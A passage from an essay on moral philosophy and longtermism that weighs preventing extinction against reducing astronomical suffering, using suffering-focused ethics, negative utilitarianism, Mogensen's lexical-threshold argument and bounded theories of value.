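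| Bad share q | Survival does harm when k is above | Improving bad futures beats preventing extinction when k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 199 |
| 5% | 19 | 3 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0 (always) |

If k is between 4 and 10, as MacAskill's moral weights suggest when the good futures contain as much happiness as the bad ones contain suffering, the conclusion differs in each row. If q is 0.1%, the philanthropist should work on preventing extinction. At 5%, survival is still good, but she should work on the bad futures first. At 30%, survival does more harm than good unless the bad futures become rarer or milder. If she considers the three values of q equally likely, she can use their average, 11.7%, and survival does more harm than good when k is above about 7.5.

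The value of preventing extinction also depends on which futures a rescued civilisation is likely to reach. In a comment on OscarD's post, Vasco Grilo argues that preventing extinction mostly makes slightly better worlds more likely, not astronomically valuable ones. OscarD thinks it more natural to spread the probability taken from extinction evenly over all the other futures. If Grilo is right, preventing extinction matters much less than the usual figures imply. But if astronomically good and astronomically bad futures become less likely in equal proportion, whether preventing extinction does good or harm stays the same.

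Using a single k can also obscure differences between causes. Suppose 5% of surviving civilisations end in incidental misery with k at 0.1, and another 0.1% end in deliberate hells with k at 100. The incidental futures subtract 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 from the value of survival. The deliberate ones are fifty times rarer but subtract 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, twenty times as much. Survival is still worth about 0.84 of a good future, and would be harmful only if k for the deliberate hells were above about 944.

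## Moral views that give suffering more weight than happiness

Two people who agree on every forecast can still choose different projects if they disagree about w, the moral weight of suffering relative to happiness. Woodard's *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being* quotes Jamie Mayerfeld's example of a drug that gives people joy as intense as the pain that anaesthesia prevents. Mayerfeld thinks it quite clear that supplying this drug would be less important than supplying anaesthesia. If he is right, w is above 1.

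A moral view is downside-focused if, given the facts, it recommends mainly making bad things less likely, and upside-focused if it recommends mainly making very good things more likely. Which label fits depends on forecasts as well as values. Classical utilitarians, for example, give happiness and suffering equal weight. They are upside-focused if they think the future offers more room for creating happiness than for preventing suffering, and downside-focused if they expect enough suffering.

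Suppose again that extinction has a 20% chance, and that the same spending would reduce either risk by the same proportion. Turning bad futures into good ones is then a better project than preventing extinction if q(1 + k) is greater than 0.2. A classical utilitarian who thinks the bad future is as bad as the good one is good has a k of 1, so she is downside-focused if the bad share q is above 10%. Someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight but otherwise agrees with her has a k of 10, and is still upside-focused if q is below 1.8%.

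One critic finds the labels unhelpful because they group people who have little in common. Someone who gives suffering slightly more weight than happiness agrees with a classical utilitarian about almost every outcome, but the labels may group her with people who think happiness is worthless. The writer who estimated that one settled civilisation in 41 comes close to the ideal replies that the labels are meant to sort views by the long-term projects they recommend, and that these fall roughly into two clusters. This writer guesses that a view is downside-focused if it gives extreme suffering about 100 times as much weight as extreme happiness, or 1,000 times to be on the safe side. Under the assumptions above, a cut-off of 100 corresponds to a q of about 0.2%. Anyone who thinks bad futures are likelier than that would need a lower cut-off.

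### Sources of asymmetry

The simplest asymmetric view multiplies all suffering by a fixed number, w. If w is 5, k is five times what it would be for a classical utilitarian. Woodard also describes a variable version, in which relieving a unit of suffering matters more when the person is suffering more. If the badness of suffering grew with its square, ten units of suffering in one person would be as bad as one unit in each of a hundred people, so k would depend on how concentrated the suffering was.

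Prioritarians think that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. This differs from giving suffering extra weight, because it depends on how well someone's life is going overall. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord tests which idea attracts people by asking whether they would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Those who would rather help the wretched person are at least partly moved by concern for the worst off.

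Giving priority to the worse off can make k very large. Suppose each further unit of lifetime welfare counts half as much as the one before. If everyone in the good future has a lifetime welfare of n, and equally many people in the bad future have −n, then k is 2ⁿ, which is 2 when n is 1 and 1,024 when n is 10.

Other views give little or no value to creating happy people. Antifrustrationists hold that a satisfied desire is no better than the absence of the desire. Tranquilists think an experience without suffering or craving is as good as an experience can be. Some person-affecting views treat creating a happy person as neutral but creating a miserable one as bad, though this neutrality is hard to make consistent. If creating someone with a welfare of 5 and creating her with a welfare of 10 are both exactly as good as creating nobody, then they are equally good, even though she would be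 better off with 10.

Critical-level utilitarianism avoids this problem by subtracting a fixed amount, the critical level, from the value of each new life. If happy lives have a welfare of 10, miserable lives have −10 and the critical level is 5, then k, the number of happy lives needed to offset one miserable life, is 15/5, or 3. At a critical level of 9, k is 19. As the critical level approaches the welfare of the happy lives, k grows without limit.

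Negative utilitarianism is the usual name for theories that tell people to minimise suffering. Ord distinguishes four kinds:

- Absolute: only suffering counts. This is also called strict negative utilitarianism.
- Lexical: happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight.
- Lexical threshold: some amount of suffering is so great that no happiness can outweigh it.
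- Weak: happiness can always outweigh suffering, but suffering counts for more. This is the view with a finite w.

Most of these theories leave the expected-value calculation intact:

| View | Effect on k | Does the expected-value sum still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering counts w times as much | Multiplies it by w | Yes |
| Priority for the worse off | Raises it, most of all when lives are extreme | Yes |
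| Creating happy people adds little value | Raises it, without limit as their value approaches zero | Yes |
| Only suffering counts | k has no finite value | Yes, on a new scale |
| Extreme suffering has lexical priority | No finite number is large enough | No |

Strict negative utilitarians assign both the good future and extinction a value of zero, so they need a new scale. They can set the bad future at −1 and calculate as before. The philanthropist's action A, which prevents extinction, adds 0.001 to the probability of the bad future, so it is worth −0.001. Action B replaces the bad future with an empty world, and action C replaces it with a good future. Both reduce the probability of the bad future by 0.001, so each is worth 0.001.

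On a lexical view, no single number can represent both extreme suffering and everything else, so the philanthropist can't add them together. She would have to calculate two expected values and use the one for everything else only to break ties. She would prefer C to B, since they prevent the same amount of extreme suffering and C also creates a good future. But exact ties are rare because almost any large decision slightly changes the probability of extreme suffering, so in practice happiness would hardly ever affect her choices. This is the only view in the table that requires a separate standard of value.

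The philosopher Clark Wolf also rejects adding happiness and suffering into a single total, but for a different reason. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods “outweighing” suffering*, he thinks happiness has value of its own but cannot cancel out suffering.

### Four futures and the gaps between them

Imagine four futures that last equally long:

- Business as usual: life stays on Earth and goes on as it does today, with poverty, disease, factory farms and wild animals that mostly die young.
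- Astronomical suffering: civilisation settles space and contains little or no happiness. Of its inhabitants, 90% suffer moderately and 10% suffer strongly or unbearably.
- Small paradise: suffering has ended and everyone is happier than anyone can be today, but life stays on Earth.
- Astronomical paradise: the same flawless conditions extend across many galaxies.

Nearly everyone would rank astronomical suffering, business as usual, small paradise and astronomical paradise in that order, from worst to best. People disagree about which gap between these futures is largest. Upside-focused people think it is the one between the two paradises, and may not even consider a small paradise especially good, while downside-focused people think it is the one between astronomical suffering and business as usual.

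Suppose astronomical paradise has a value of 1 and spans 10²² star systems. One happy planet is then worth about 10⁻²², so small paradise and business as usual are both close to zero. The gap between small and astronomical paradise is about 1, and the gap between astronomical suffering and business as usual is about k. If the same effort moves the same amount of probability across either gap, it does more good across the larger one, so a view is downside-focused in this example if k is above 1.

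That may require a large w, because the two astronomical futures aren't equally extreme. In the paradise, resources are used to create as much flourishing as possible, while most people in the bad future suffer only moderately. Suppose, for illustration, that moderate suffering is a hundredth as intense as the happiness in the paradise, and strong suffering a tenth. The efficiency ratio e is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019, and w has to exceed about 53 before k exceeds 1. If the bad future contained minds designed to feel agony, a w slightly above 1 could be enough.

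The gaps also explain why someone concerned only with suffering wouldn't put most of her effort into creating utopia. Suppose business as usual and astronomical suffering each have a 10% chance, and each star system in a future with astronomical suffering contains as much suffering as Earth does now. Turning every business-as-usual future into a small paradise would prevent a tenth of one Earth's suffering in expectation, while cutting the chance of astronomical suffering by one percentage point would prevent 10²⁰ Earths' worth.

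Now add a flawed paradise, an astronomical civilisation in which 99% of people are very happy and 1% live in constant misery. With 10³² inhabitants, it has 10³⁰ miserable ones. If each miserable life is m times as bad as a happy life is good, its value is 0.99 − 0.01m. That is 0.89 when m is 10, zero when m is 99 and about −9 when m is 1,000. The same civilisation can thus be almost as good as a perfect one, no better than extinction or far worse, depending on the view:

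| View | Largest gap | Gap between the two paradises | Position of the flawed paradise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upside-focused | Small to astronomical paradise | The largest of all | Close to astronomical paradise |
| Weakly downside-focused | Astronomical suffering to business as usual | Large, but not the largest | Near business as usual |
| Lexical priority for extreme suffering | Astronomical suffering to business as usual | Matters only as a tie-breaker | Below business as usual |
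| Strict negative utilitarianism | Astronomical suffering to business as usual | None | Between astronomical suffering and business as usual |

Almost everyone would want to relieve the misery of the 1% while leaving the others happy. People disagree about whether to prevent the whole civilisation from existing if that is the only way to prevent this misery.

### Whether an empty world would be best

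Ord traces negative utilitarianism to remarks by Karl Popper, who meant "minimise suffering" only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart named the theory and raised what became the standard objection, that a consistent negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even violently, because dying would involve less suffering than everyday life. Ord adds that if most lives contain more bad than good, saving lives in hospitals usually does harm.

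Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that classical utilitarianism faces a parallel problem, because it would require someone to kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total well-being was higher, if that were possible. Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, accepts that many familiar counterexamples have such parallels and so do little to help people choose between negative and classical utilitarianism. This defends negative utilitarianism only against classical utilitarianism, since someone who thinks it wrong to kill people for the sake of a better total can reject both.

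Another reply distinguishes how good an outcome is from what people may do to bring it about. Someone could think that an empty world would contain less that is bad and still believe that nobody may kill to create it. The writer who described the four futures says that downside-focused people should not increase extinction risks and should look for cooperative ways to prevent suffering. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, revises the theory by basing it on the frustration of needs instead of pain. In this version, nobody has a direct duty to prevent a frustration that an autonomous person has chosen to accept.

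The objection doesn't apply to every asymmetric view. By the break-even condition, if q is 1% and e is no higher than 1, a view can give suffering 50 times the weight of happiness without making extinction preferable.

### Ord's case against extra weight

Ord has two objections to a finite w. The first is that it may be incoherent, since there is no natural unit for comparing happiness with suffering. The obvious common scale is how much each contributes to a person's well-being. In a video posted on the EA Forum, Benthamite suggests another scale, on which one unit of happiness is the most that a brain made from a fixed number of particles could feel, and one unit of suffering is the most that a brain made from the same number could feel. It then makes sense to say that a unit of suffering matters twice as much as a unit of happiness. With these units, e is 1 by definition for purpose-built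 minds, and any difference in intensity becomes part of w. This doesn't affect the choice of projects, because k is the same however a person divides it between e and w.

The other objection is harder to answer. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, with both measured by their effect on well-being. The trade makes each person better off. But if suffering counts three times as much as happiness morally, the trade's moral value is 10 − 15 = −5, so it makes the outcome morally worse. In Ord's example, it could be wrong to stay hungry until the end of a film, even if staying would make you better off.

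Woodard points out that this conflicts with the Pareto principle, according to which an outcome can't be worse than another if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. He considers this a significant objection to asymmetric views, though not a decisive one, since some people also defend forms of egalitarianism that conflict with the principle.

Prioritarians avoid the objection when no risk is involved. They give extra weight to people who are badly off overall, so a trade that improves a person's life overall also improves the outcome. Another reply is that suffering counts for more in a person's own well-being. A trade of equal amounts of pleasure and pain would then leave anyone worse off, so what is good for people would not conflict with what is morally good. Woodard thinks this view is coherent but hard to test. When he tries to compare half an hour in a warm bath with an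 equally intense half-hour of cold, he can't tell whether he is judging how strong the feelings are or how much they matter.

These replies are enough for many people who worry about the worst futures, because they are concerned about some people suffering so that others can be happy. Someone can accept that a person's own joys make up for her pains and still deny that a stranger's joys do. Ord also doesn't object to classical utilitarians who concentrate on suffering because it is often easier to relieve suffering than to create happiness. They can be downside-focused even though they give suffering and happiness equal weight (w = 1).

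### Pinpricks, paradises and small hells

Ord raises two objections to the stricter theories. If only suffering counts, it doesn't matter whether a utopia without suffering keeps its love and joy or declines to a life of muzak and potatoes. Lexical negative utilitarianism avoids this problem by letting happiness break ties, but it still gives preventing any suffering priority over any amount of happiness. Suppose someone in the utopia pricks her thumb on a rose thorn, and the scent of the rose more than makes up for the pain. A lexical negative utilitarian should be willing to give up all the joy in that world to prevent the pinprick.

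Adding up small pains can force even people who care only about suffering to prefer a hell to a near-perfect paradise. If 1,000 people in the hell each suffer a million units of pain and 10³² people in the paradise each suffer one unit, the hell contains 10⁹ units and the paradise 10³², so a strict negative utilitarian must choose the hell. Vinding's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* responds by comparing this result with the repugnant conclusions of rival theories. Classical utilitarians have to accept the same hell if it gives one extra unit of pleasure to each of 10³² people who are already blissful. Both results come from letting tiny amounts add up without limit. Gustafsson claims to have a new counterexample with no classical parallel, but the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* argues that classical utilitarianism faces analogous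 cases that are worse.

A lexical threshold avoids both the pinprick and the small hell, because mild pains can never add up to torture. Ord's objection is that it requires a sudden jump somewhere. His argument has four steps:

1. Take a million people in agony and reduce the intensity in barely noticeable steps until each feels only a pinprick. If no step makes the suffering infinitely less bad, the agony is only finitely many times as bad as the pinpricks.
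2. Reduce the number of people from a million to one. Unless one extra pinprick can make things infinitely worse, the agony is still only finitely many times as bad as a single pinprick.
3. Some amount of happiness, perhaps a happy year, outweighs a single pinprick.
4. If adding happiness can always add more value, enough of it will outweigh the agony.

In a reply quoted in the forum post *Against negative utilitarianism*, Knutsson rejects the last step. If the total value of happiness could never exceed a million units, no amount of happiness could outweigh two million units of suffering. The post answers that the earlier steps still hold even with a ceiling on happiness, so a large enough number of headaches would be at least as bad as the worst torture.

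### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that people who reject negative utilitarianism may already accept premises that lead to a lexical threshold. His argument compares whole lives instead of single pains, and its two main premises are:

- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
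- However many good lives are added to a population, adding enough lives that aren't worth living alongside them makes the outcome worse overall.

Mogensen also assumes that any two populations can be compared, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the comparison.

Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number of barely bad lives, such as a thousand. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two thousand barely bad ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion. That contradicts the first premise, that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones. So even one tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad lives.

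By the second premise, for any number of wonderful lives, some number of barely bad lives would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than all those barely bad lives, so adding it to the future makes the future worse, however many wonderful lives are added with it. Someone will almost certainly live such a tortured life, so it seems to follow that it would be better if no more people ever came into existence. Mogensen calls this the greatest drawback of accepting the conclusion.

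He notes that the threshold for torture could be so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever reach it, and that people may have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on the total value of lives. Giving up the assumption that all populations are comparable helps only a little, because the argument then shows that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any number of good ones. One estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10²⁸, so ten billion would be one in every 10¹⁸ of them.

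Some readers may find the conclusion plausible anyway because of Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in abject misery. Vinding uses the story to question whether good lives can justify terrible ones, and notes that about 200 million people rate their own lives in the worst category. Mogensen thinks readers object because the citizens are using the child. He imagines instead that she lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her, but helping her would destroy that happiness. In that case, he no longer finds it obvious that the citizens should help. Mayerfeld has the same intuition about a similar case whether or not anyone is using the victim. The story therefore can't settle whether bliss can outweigh such misery.

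People who reject the first premise usually have to accept that enough lives that are not quite worth living would be worse than ten billion lives of torture. This follows from adding up welfare in the ordinary way, though many people find it repugnant.

Mogensen also explores rejecting the second premise. Suppose each life has one score for deep goods and bads, such as autonomy and meaning, and another for trivial ones, and that the deep score always takes precedence. Barely bad lives have a deep score of zero, so no number of them can outweigh a life with real meaning. Torture and flourishing both affect the deep score, so they can be weighed against each other. If a tortured life scored −3 and a flourishing one 1, a flawed paradise with 1% of its people in torture would have an average deep score of 0.99 − 0.03 = 0.96. Enough flourishing lives could therefore make up for torture, although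 happiness in trivial matters couldn't.

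## Limits on how good or bad a future can be

The calculations so far mostly treat value as proportional to size, so that a civilisation filling 10²² star systems is 10²² times as good as an equally happy one around a single star. Many people find that hard to believe. On a bounded view, there is a limit to how good an outcome can be, how bad it can be, or both, however large the civilisation grows. If goodness has a limit and badness has no matching limit, the badness ratio k can be enormous, even for someone who weighs a happy life and a miserable life equally.

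### A utopia around one star

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They live in peace and stay in our solar system, science advances safely, nature recovers, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Intuitively, this future seems to achieve a large fraction of the best anyone could hope for, but if value is proportional to resources, it achieves only about 10⁻²² of what humanity could.

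Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of this utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. If value is proportional to size, the gamble is worth about 10⁻⁵ as much as a near-best future and the guarantee about 10⁻²² as much, so the gamble is better by a factor of 10¹⁷. Moorhouse and MacAskill find something intuitively wrong with this ranking. Someone could also accept the ranking and still think it wrong to take the gamble, because it imposes a terrible risk on other people, but that is a different objection.

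A limit on value reverses the ranking. In the simplest version, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls bounded total utilitarianism, the value of an outcome is

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ),

where v₁ is the wellbeing of the first individual, v₂ that of the second and so on, and f is a function that always increases but never passes some upper limit. More happiness always makes the world better, but by less and less. For illustration, let x be the number of star systems that each contain a common-sense utopia, and let f(x) = x/(x + 0.25), which has a limit of 1.

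| Star systems with a common-sense utopia | Value if proportional to size | Value with a limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻²² | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.976 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.99975 |
| 10²² | 1 | Almost exactly 1 |

The guarantee is now worth 0.8 and the gamble still only about 0.00001.

Limits on value also help with the St Petersburg game, a puzzle in decision theory. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with every head. Each further head is half as likely but pays twice as much, so the expected prize is infinite, and someone who maximised it would pay any price to play. If the value of a prize can't exceed some limit, the game has a finite expected value.

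An upper limit can also be used to defend Dichotomy, because most surviving civilisations might end up close to it. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this works only if the limit lies within a fairly narrow range. It has to be low enough for most civilisations to approach it. But if it were so low that the world had nearly reached it already, a long future would offer little further gain, and avoiding existential catastrophe would lose its special importance.

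### Whether badness has a limit too

The same intuition doesn't carry over to bad futures. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can let this future happen or create a powerful technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering begins or produce the same future with ten times as many victims.

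If a hell with ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, she should create the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. The paper describes this answer as fairly plausible, though not obvious. (The paper applies the 10% to the painless ending, but the arithmetic works only if it is the chance of the larger hell.) By contrast, a utopia ten times as large doesn't seem nearly ten times as good.

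Suppose badness had a limit of −1 and approached it as goodness approaches 1 in the table. One Infernotopia would be worth −0.8 and ten would be worth −0.976, so a decision-maker facing one should accept up to an 82% chance of ten for the remaining chance of escape. The worse things already are, the more recklessly she should risk adding victims. If she started with a thousand Infernotopias, she should risk ten thousand for about a one in 4,400 chance of escape.

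Moorhouse and MacAskill give two other cases against a lower limit. Both start from a world with no goods and so much suffering that its value is −0.99:

- If goods and bads each have their own limit, adding any amount of further torture costs at most 0.01. With the function above, adding a hundredth of a common-sense utopia gains nearly 0.04. It would therefore be an improvement to create a billion happy people at the price of filling the rest of the universe with torture.
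- If the limit applies to goods minus bads, a coin flip between vastly more torture and enough happiness to cancel the existing suffering has an expected value of about −0.5. That is better than −0.99, so the decision-maker should take the bet.

These are strong reasons to reject a lower limit, but there is also a negative version of the St Petersburg game, in which the number of victims doubles with every head. Someone whose view has no lower limit would accept any sacrifice to avoid it. So a person who adopts an upper limit to keep tiny probabilities from controlling her decisions has the same reason to adopt a lower one, but the Infernotopia case gives her a reason not to.

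### When a tiny chance of hell outweighs survival

Suppose value has an upper limit but no lower one. If the upper limit is 1, one Infernotopia is worth −1, and badness grows in proportion to size, then a hell that fills all 10²² accessible star systems is worth −10²². The worst feasible future is probably worse still, because anyone who used all those resources to cause suffering, perhaps to carry out a threat, could make each system worse than an Infernotopia.

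With k at 10²², the break-even condition implies that survival is bad in expectation once the chance of this hell exceeds about 10⁻²², even if every other surviving civilisation reaches the upper limit. That is roughly the chance of tossing 73 heads in a row. *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that if the view is correct, promoting human extinction might be one of the best things to do, and treats this as a serious problem for the view. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the conclusion might not follow if aliens would settle our part of the cosmos in our absence and were even more likely than us to produce a hell.

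The figure of 10²² needs more than the absence of a lower limit. It also depends on how fast badness grows, since a quantity can grow forever and still grow slowly:

| How badness grows with the size of the hell | Badness ratio k | Survival is bad in expectation if the chance of hell exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 10²² | 10⁻²² |
| With the square root of size | 10¹¹ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| By one unit for each tenfold increase | 23 | About 4% |

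In all of these rows, there is no moral limit on how bad a future can be. The Infernotopia case supports the first row, but it tests only one tenfold increase, and going from one star system to 10²² takes 22 such increases. Someone could trust their judgement about the first increase but be much less sure that it holds for every later one.

If badness does grow in proportion to size, the philanthropist's Action A, which prevents extinction, is worth about −10¹⁹. Actions B and C, which replace the bad future with an empty world and with a good one, are each worth about 10¹⁹, and the extra 0.001 that C gains by creating a good future no longer matters. A fourth project, keeping a hell small if it happens, would become just as attractive as B and C. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so confining a hell to one of them would remove almost all of its badness.

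### Joint and separate aggregation

Real civilisations contain both goods and bads, so a bounded view also needs a rule for combining them. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the limit. Separate aggregation limits the goods and the bads individually (or leaves the bads unlimited) before subtracting the bads from the goods. If g is the amount of good, b is the amount of bad, and f is the function that applies the limit, the joint value is f(g − b), and the separate value with matching limits is f(g) − f(b).

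Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a future that has 5 units of good and none of bad. If a unit is what one star system can produce, the function above gives:

| Future | Joint aggregation | Separate aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 goods and 1 bad | f(9) = 0.973 | f(10) − f(1) = 0.176 |
| 5 goods and no bads | f(5) = 0.952 | f(5) = 0.952 |

The first future is slightly better with joint aggregation but much worse with separate aggregation. With separate aggregation, the five extra goods add only 0.024 because the total value of goods is already close to its limit, while the single bad subtracts 0.8 because it is the first one counted on the separate scale for bads.

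The difference grows in a civilisation that spans the cosmos. Suppose one part in 10²² of its resources goes to producing bads and the rest to producing goods. That fraction amounts to a single star system's worth of resources. The same fraction of today's global wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. On the separate view, the bads still subtract 0.8, leaving a total of 0.2. This future is therefore not "mostly great", which Moorhouse and MacAskill define as achieving more than half the value of a best feasible future.

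The next table applies each rule to several futures, with rounded values. In the last column, badness has no limit and each star system of misery counts as −1.

| Future | Proportional to size | Joint | Separate, limits on both | Separate, no lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common-sense utopia and nothing else | 10⁻²² | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10²² star systems, all good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All good except one | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
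| 99% good, 1% bad | 0.98 | 1 | 0 | −10²⁰ |
| Half good, half bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 × 10²¹ |
| Half good, half bad, plus one common-sense utopia | 10⁻²² | 0.8 | 0 | −5 × 10²¹ |

On the separate view without a lower limit, a universe that is 99% paradise and 1% misery is vastly worse than an empty one, so someone with this view would behave much like a negative utilitarian. With limits on both sides, her priorities would be strange. Shrinking the bad part from half the universe to 1% would add almost no value, while removing the last miserable star system would add 0.8. She would need a strategy beyond preventing extinction and preventing hell, because a civilisation that has avoided both can still contain the last traces of misery.

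Setting a higher limit on goods than on bads also leads to an odd result. If goods could be worth up to 2 and bads only down to −1, a universe with a thousand star systems of misery and one common-sense utopia would be worth 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which is better than an empty universe. If the upper limit were raised so far that one miserable star system hardly mattered, one common-sense utopia would hardly matter either, and common-sense utopia was the main reason for having a limit.

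The last row of the table illustrates Moorhouse and MacAskill's "scale-tipping" objection to joint aggregation. When goods and bads cancel exactly, the future is no better than extinction. Adding a happy civilisation around one more star raises its value to 0.8, although this changes only one star system in 10²² and leaves half the universe in misery. It seems wrong that so small a change could turn a worthless future into a mostly great one.

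A different kind of joint view avoids this by multiplying the average wellbeing of all individuals by a bounded function of how many there are. In a universe with 10³² people, half of them happy and half equally miserable, the average is zero. Adding a hundred billion happy people raises the average by only about 10⁻²¹, so the overall value barely changes. But if badness has no limit, a small chance of a huge hell still makes survival bad in expectation.

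Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate aggregation the more natural rule, and the separate view without a lower limit perhaps the least implausible bounded view. However, separate aggregation requires a way to decide what counts as one good or one bad, which joint aggregation does not. If the units are moments, every headache in a happy life is added to the total of bads, and a vast civilisation of happy people would contain enough headaches to cancel its value. If the units are whole lives, those headaches don't count as bads, because the lives that contain them are good overall. Whether a near-utopia is judged good could therefore depend on a choice of unit that seems to have little to do with how good it is.

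### If the limit applies to the whole universe

All these results assume that the limit applies to the value of what humanity does. The more obvious choice is to apply it to the value of the whole universe, which may contain very many alien civilisations. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) studied theories on which the value of a world isn't the sum of what each individual contributes. They found that several such theories converge with additive theories when the background population, which nobody can affect, is large enough. Average utilitarianism, for example, converges with critical-level utilitarianism, and various egalitarian theories converge with prioritarianism. They argue that the real background population may be large enough for this to matter in practice.

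This happens to bounded views because a small enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight. Suppose the rest of the universe already contains as much good as 10³⁰ common-sense utopias. Adding one more raises f by a minute amount, and adding 10²² raises it by 10²² times that amount, to within one part in a hundred million. A utopia around one star is then once again worth about 10⁻²² of what humanity could achieve, so the limit no longer matches common sense.

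*Beyond Existential Risk* makes the same point but adds that someone with a bounded view would still care much more about losses than about gains. How much more depends on how she combines goods and bads. With joint aggregation, the curve has nearly the same slope in both directions, so a unit of bad counts about as much as a unit of good. With separate aggregation and limits on both sides, the weights depend on how much good and bad the aliens add to the background. If the background contains ten times as much good as bad, the goods are further along their curve, and with the function above a unit of bad counts 100 times as much as a unit of good. If it contains ten times as much bad as good, a unit of bad counts a hundredth as much. If goodness is limited but badness is not, 10³⁰ existing utopias make further goods practically worthless, while each new hell counts in full.

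So a view can be almost proportional for goods and for bads and still have a huge k. Appealing to a large universe removes the extreme result only if goods and bads are aggregated jointly, or if we have reason to think the background goods and bads are about equally large.

Many people also find it absurd that the best thing to do today should depend on the welfare of ancient societies or distant aliens. They could avoid this by limiting only the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some of them. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and humanity has two options:

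| Option | If the rest is worth 0 | If the rest is worth 100 | Possible totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Adds 1 | Adds 1 | 1 or 101 |
| Variable | Adds 102 | Subtracts 98 | 2 or 102 |

The variable option gives the universe better prospects, since its two equally likely totals are 2 and 102, compared with 1 and 101 for the steady option. But with limits of 1 and −1 on humanity's contribution, the steady option is worth 0.8 and the variable one about 0. Someone who limited only humanity's contribution would therefore choose the steady option, even though it gives the universe as a whole worse prospects.

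### Averaging over different views

Every one of these views has serious problems, so a reasonable person might give some credence to several of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three, each held with a credence of one third. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view, and use −10,000 as a mild stand-in for the enormous badness that is possible without a lower limit:

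| Outcome | No limits | Limits above and below | Upper limit only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.533 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | −3,334 |

They then compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If "dystopia" means the worst feasible future and a near-best future is worth about 1, the options compare as follows:

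| View | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits above and below | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Upper limit only | 0.77 | −999 |
| Average of the three | 0.53 | −333 |

Someone who is certain that value has no limits should strongly prefer the upside-focused option, but someone who averages over the three views should consider it a loss hundreds of times as large as the loss from going extinct instead of reaching a best feasible future. This result is due entirely to the view that value has only an upper limit. If she split the rest of her credence equally between the other two views, she would have to give that view less than about 0.02% for the upside-focused option to come out ahead. The option would also come out ahead if the dystopia were mild enough to have an average value above −1.7.

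The average depends on the assumption that the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views. The views themselves don't require this, because each one specifies only how large its own gaps are relative to one another. Multiplying all of one view's values by a thousand would leave its implications unchanged but give it a thousand times as much influence on the average.

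One could instead assume that either the gap between extinction and the worst feasible future or the whole range from worst to best is the same size on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest comparing views in pairs. The view with no limits and the view with only an upper limit both treat badness as proportional, so the worst future is plausibly equally bad on both. The gap between zero and the upper limit is plausibly the same on the two views that have one. If that limit is 1, the worst feasible future is worth −10,000 on both views without a lower limit, and the best feasible future is worth 10,000 on the view with no limits.

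Recalculating the averages with these assumptions gives the following results. The units differ from row to row, so values can be compared only within a row.

| What the views agree about | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | Safety |
| Extinction to worst | 0.27 | 0.37 | Upside |
| Worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 | Upside |
| Gaps matched in pairs | 167 | 1,667 | Upside |

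The probabilities, the credences and the three views are the same in every row. Only the exchange rate between the views has changed.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three methods because they make a view's influence depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. If the best feasible future always counts as 1, anyone who learned this should have given the view with no limits less than a billionth of its previous weight when judging a project of known size. It would be strange if a view on which scale matters lost nearly all its influence because more turned out to be at stake.

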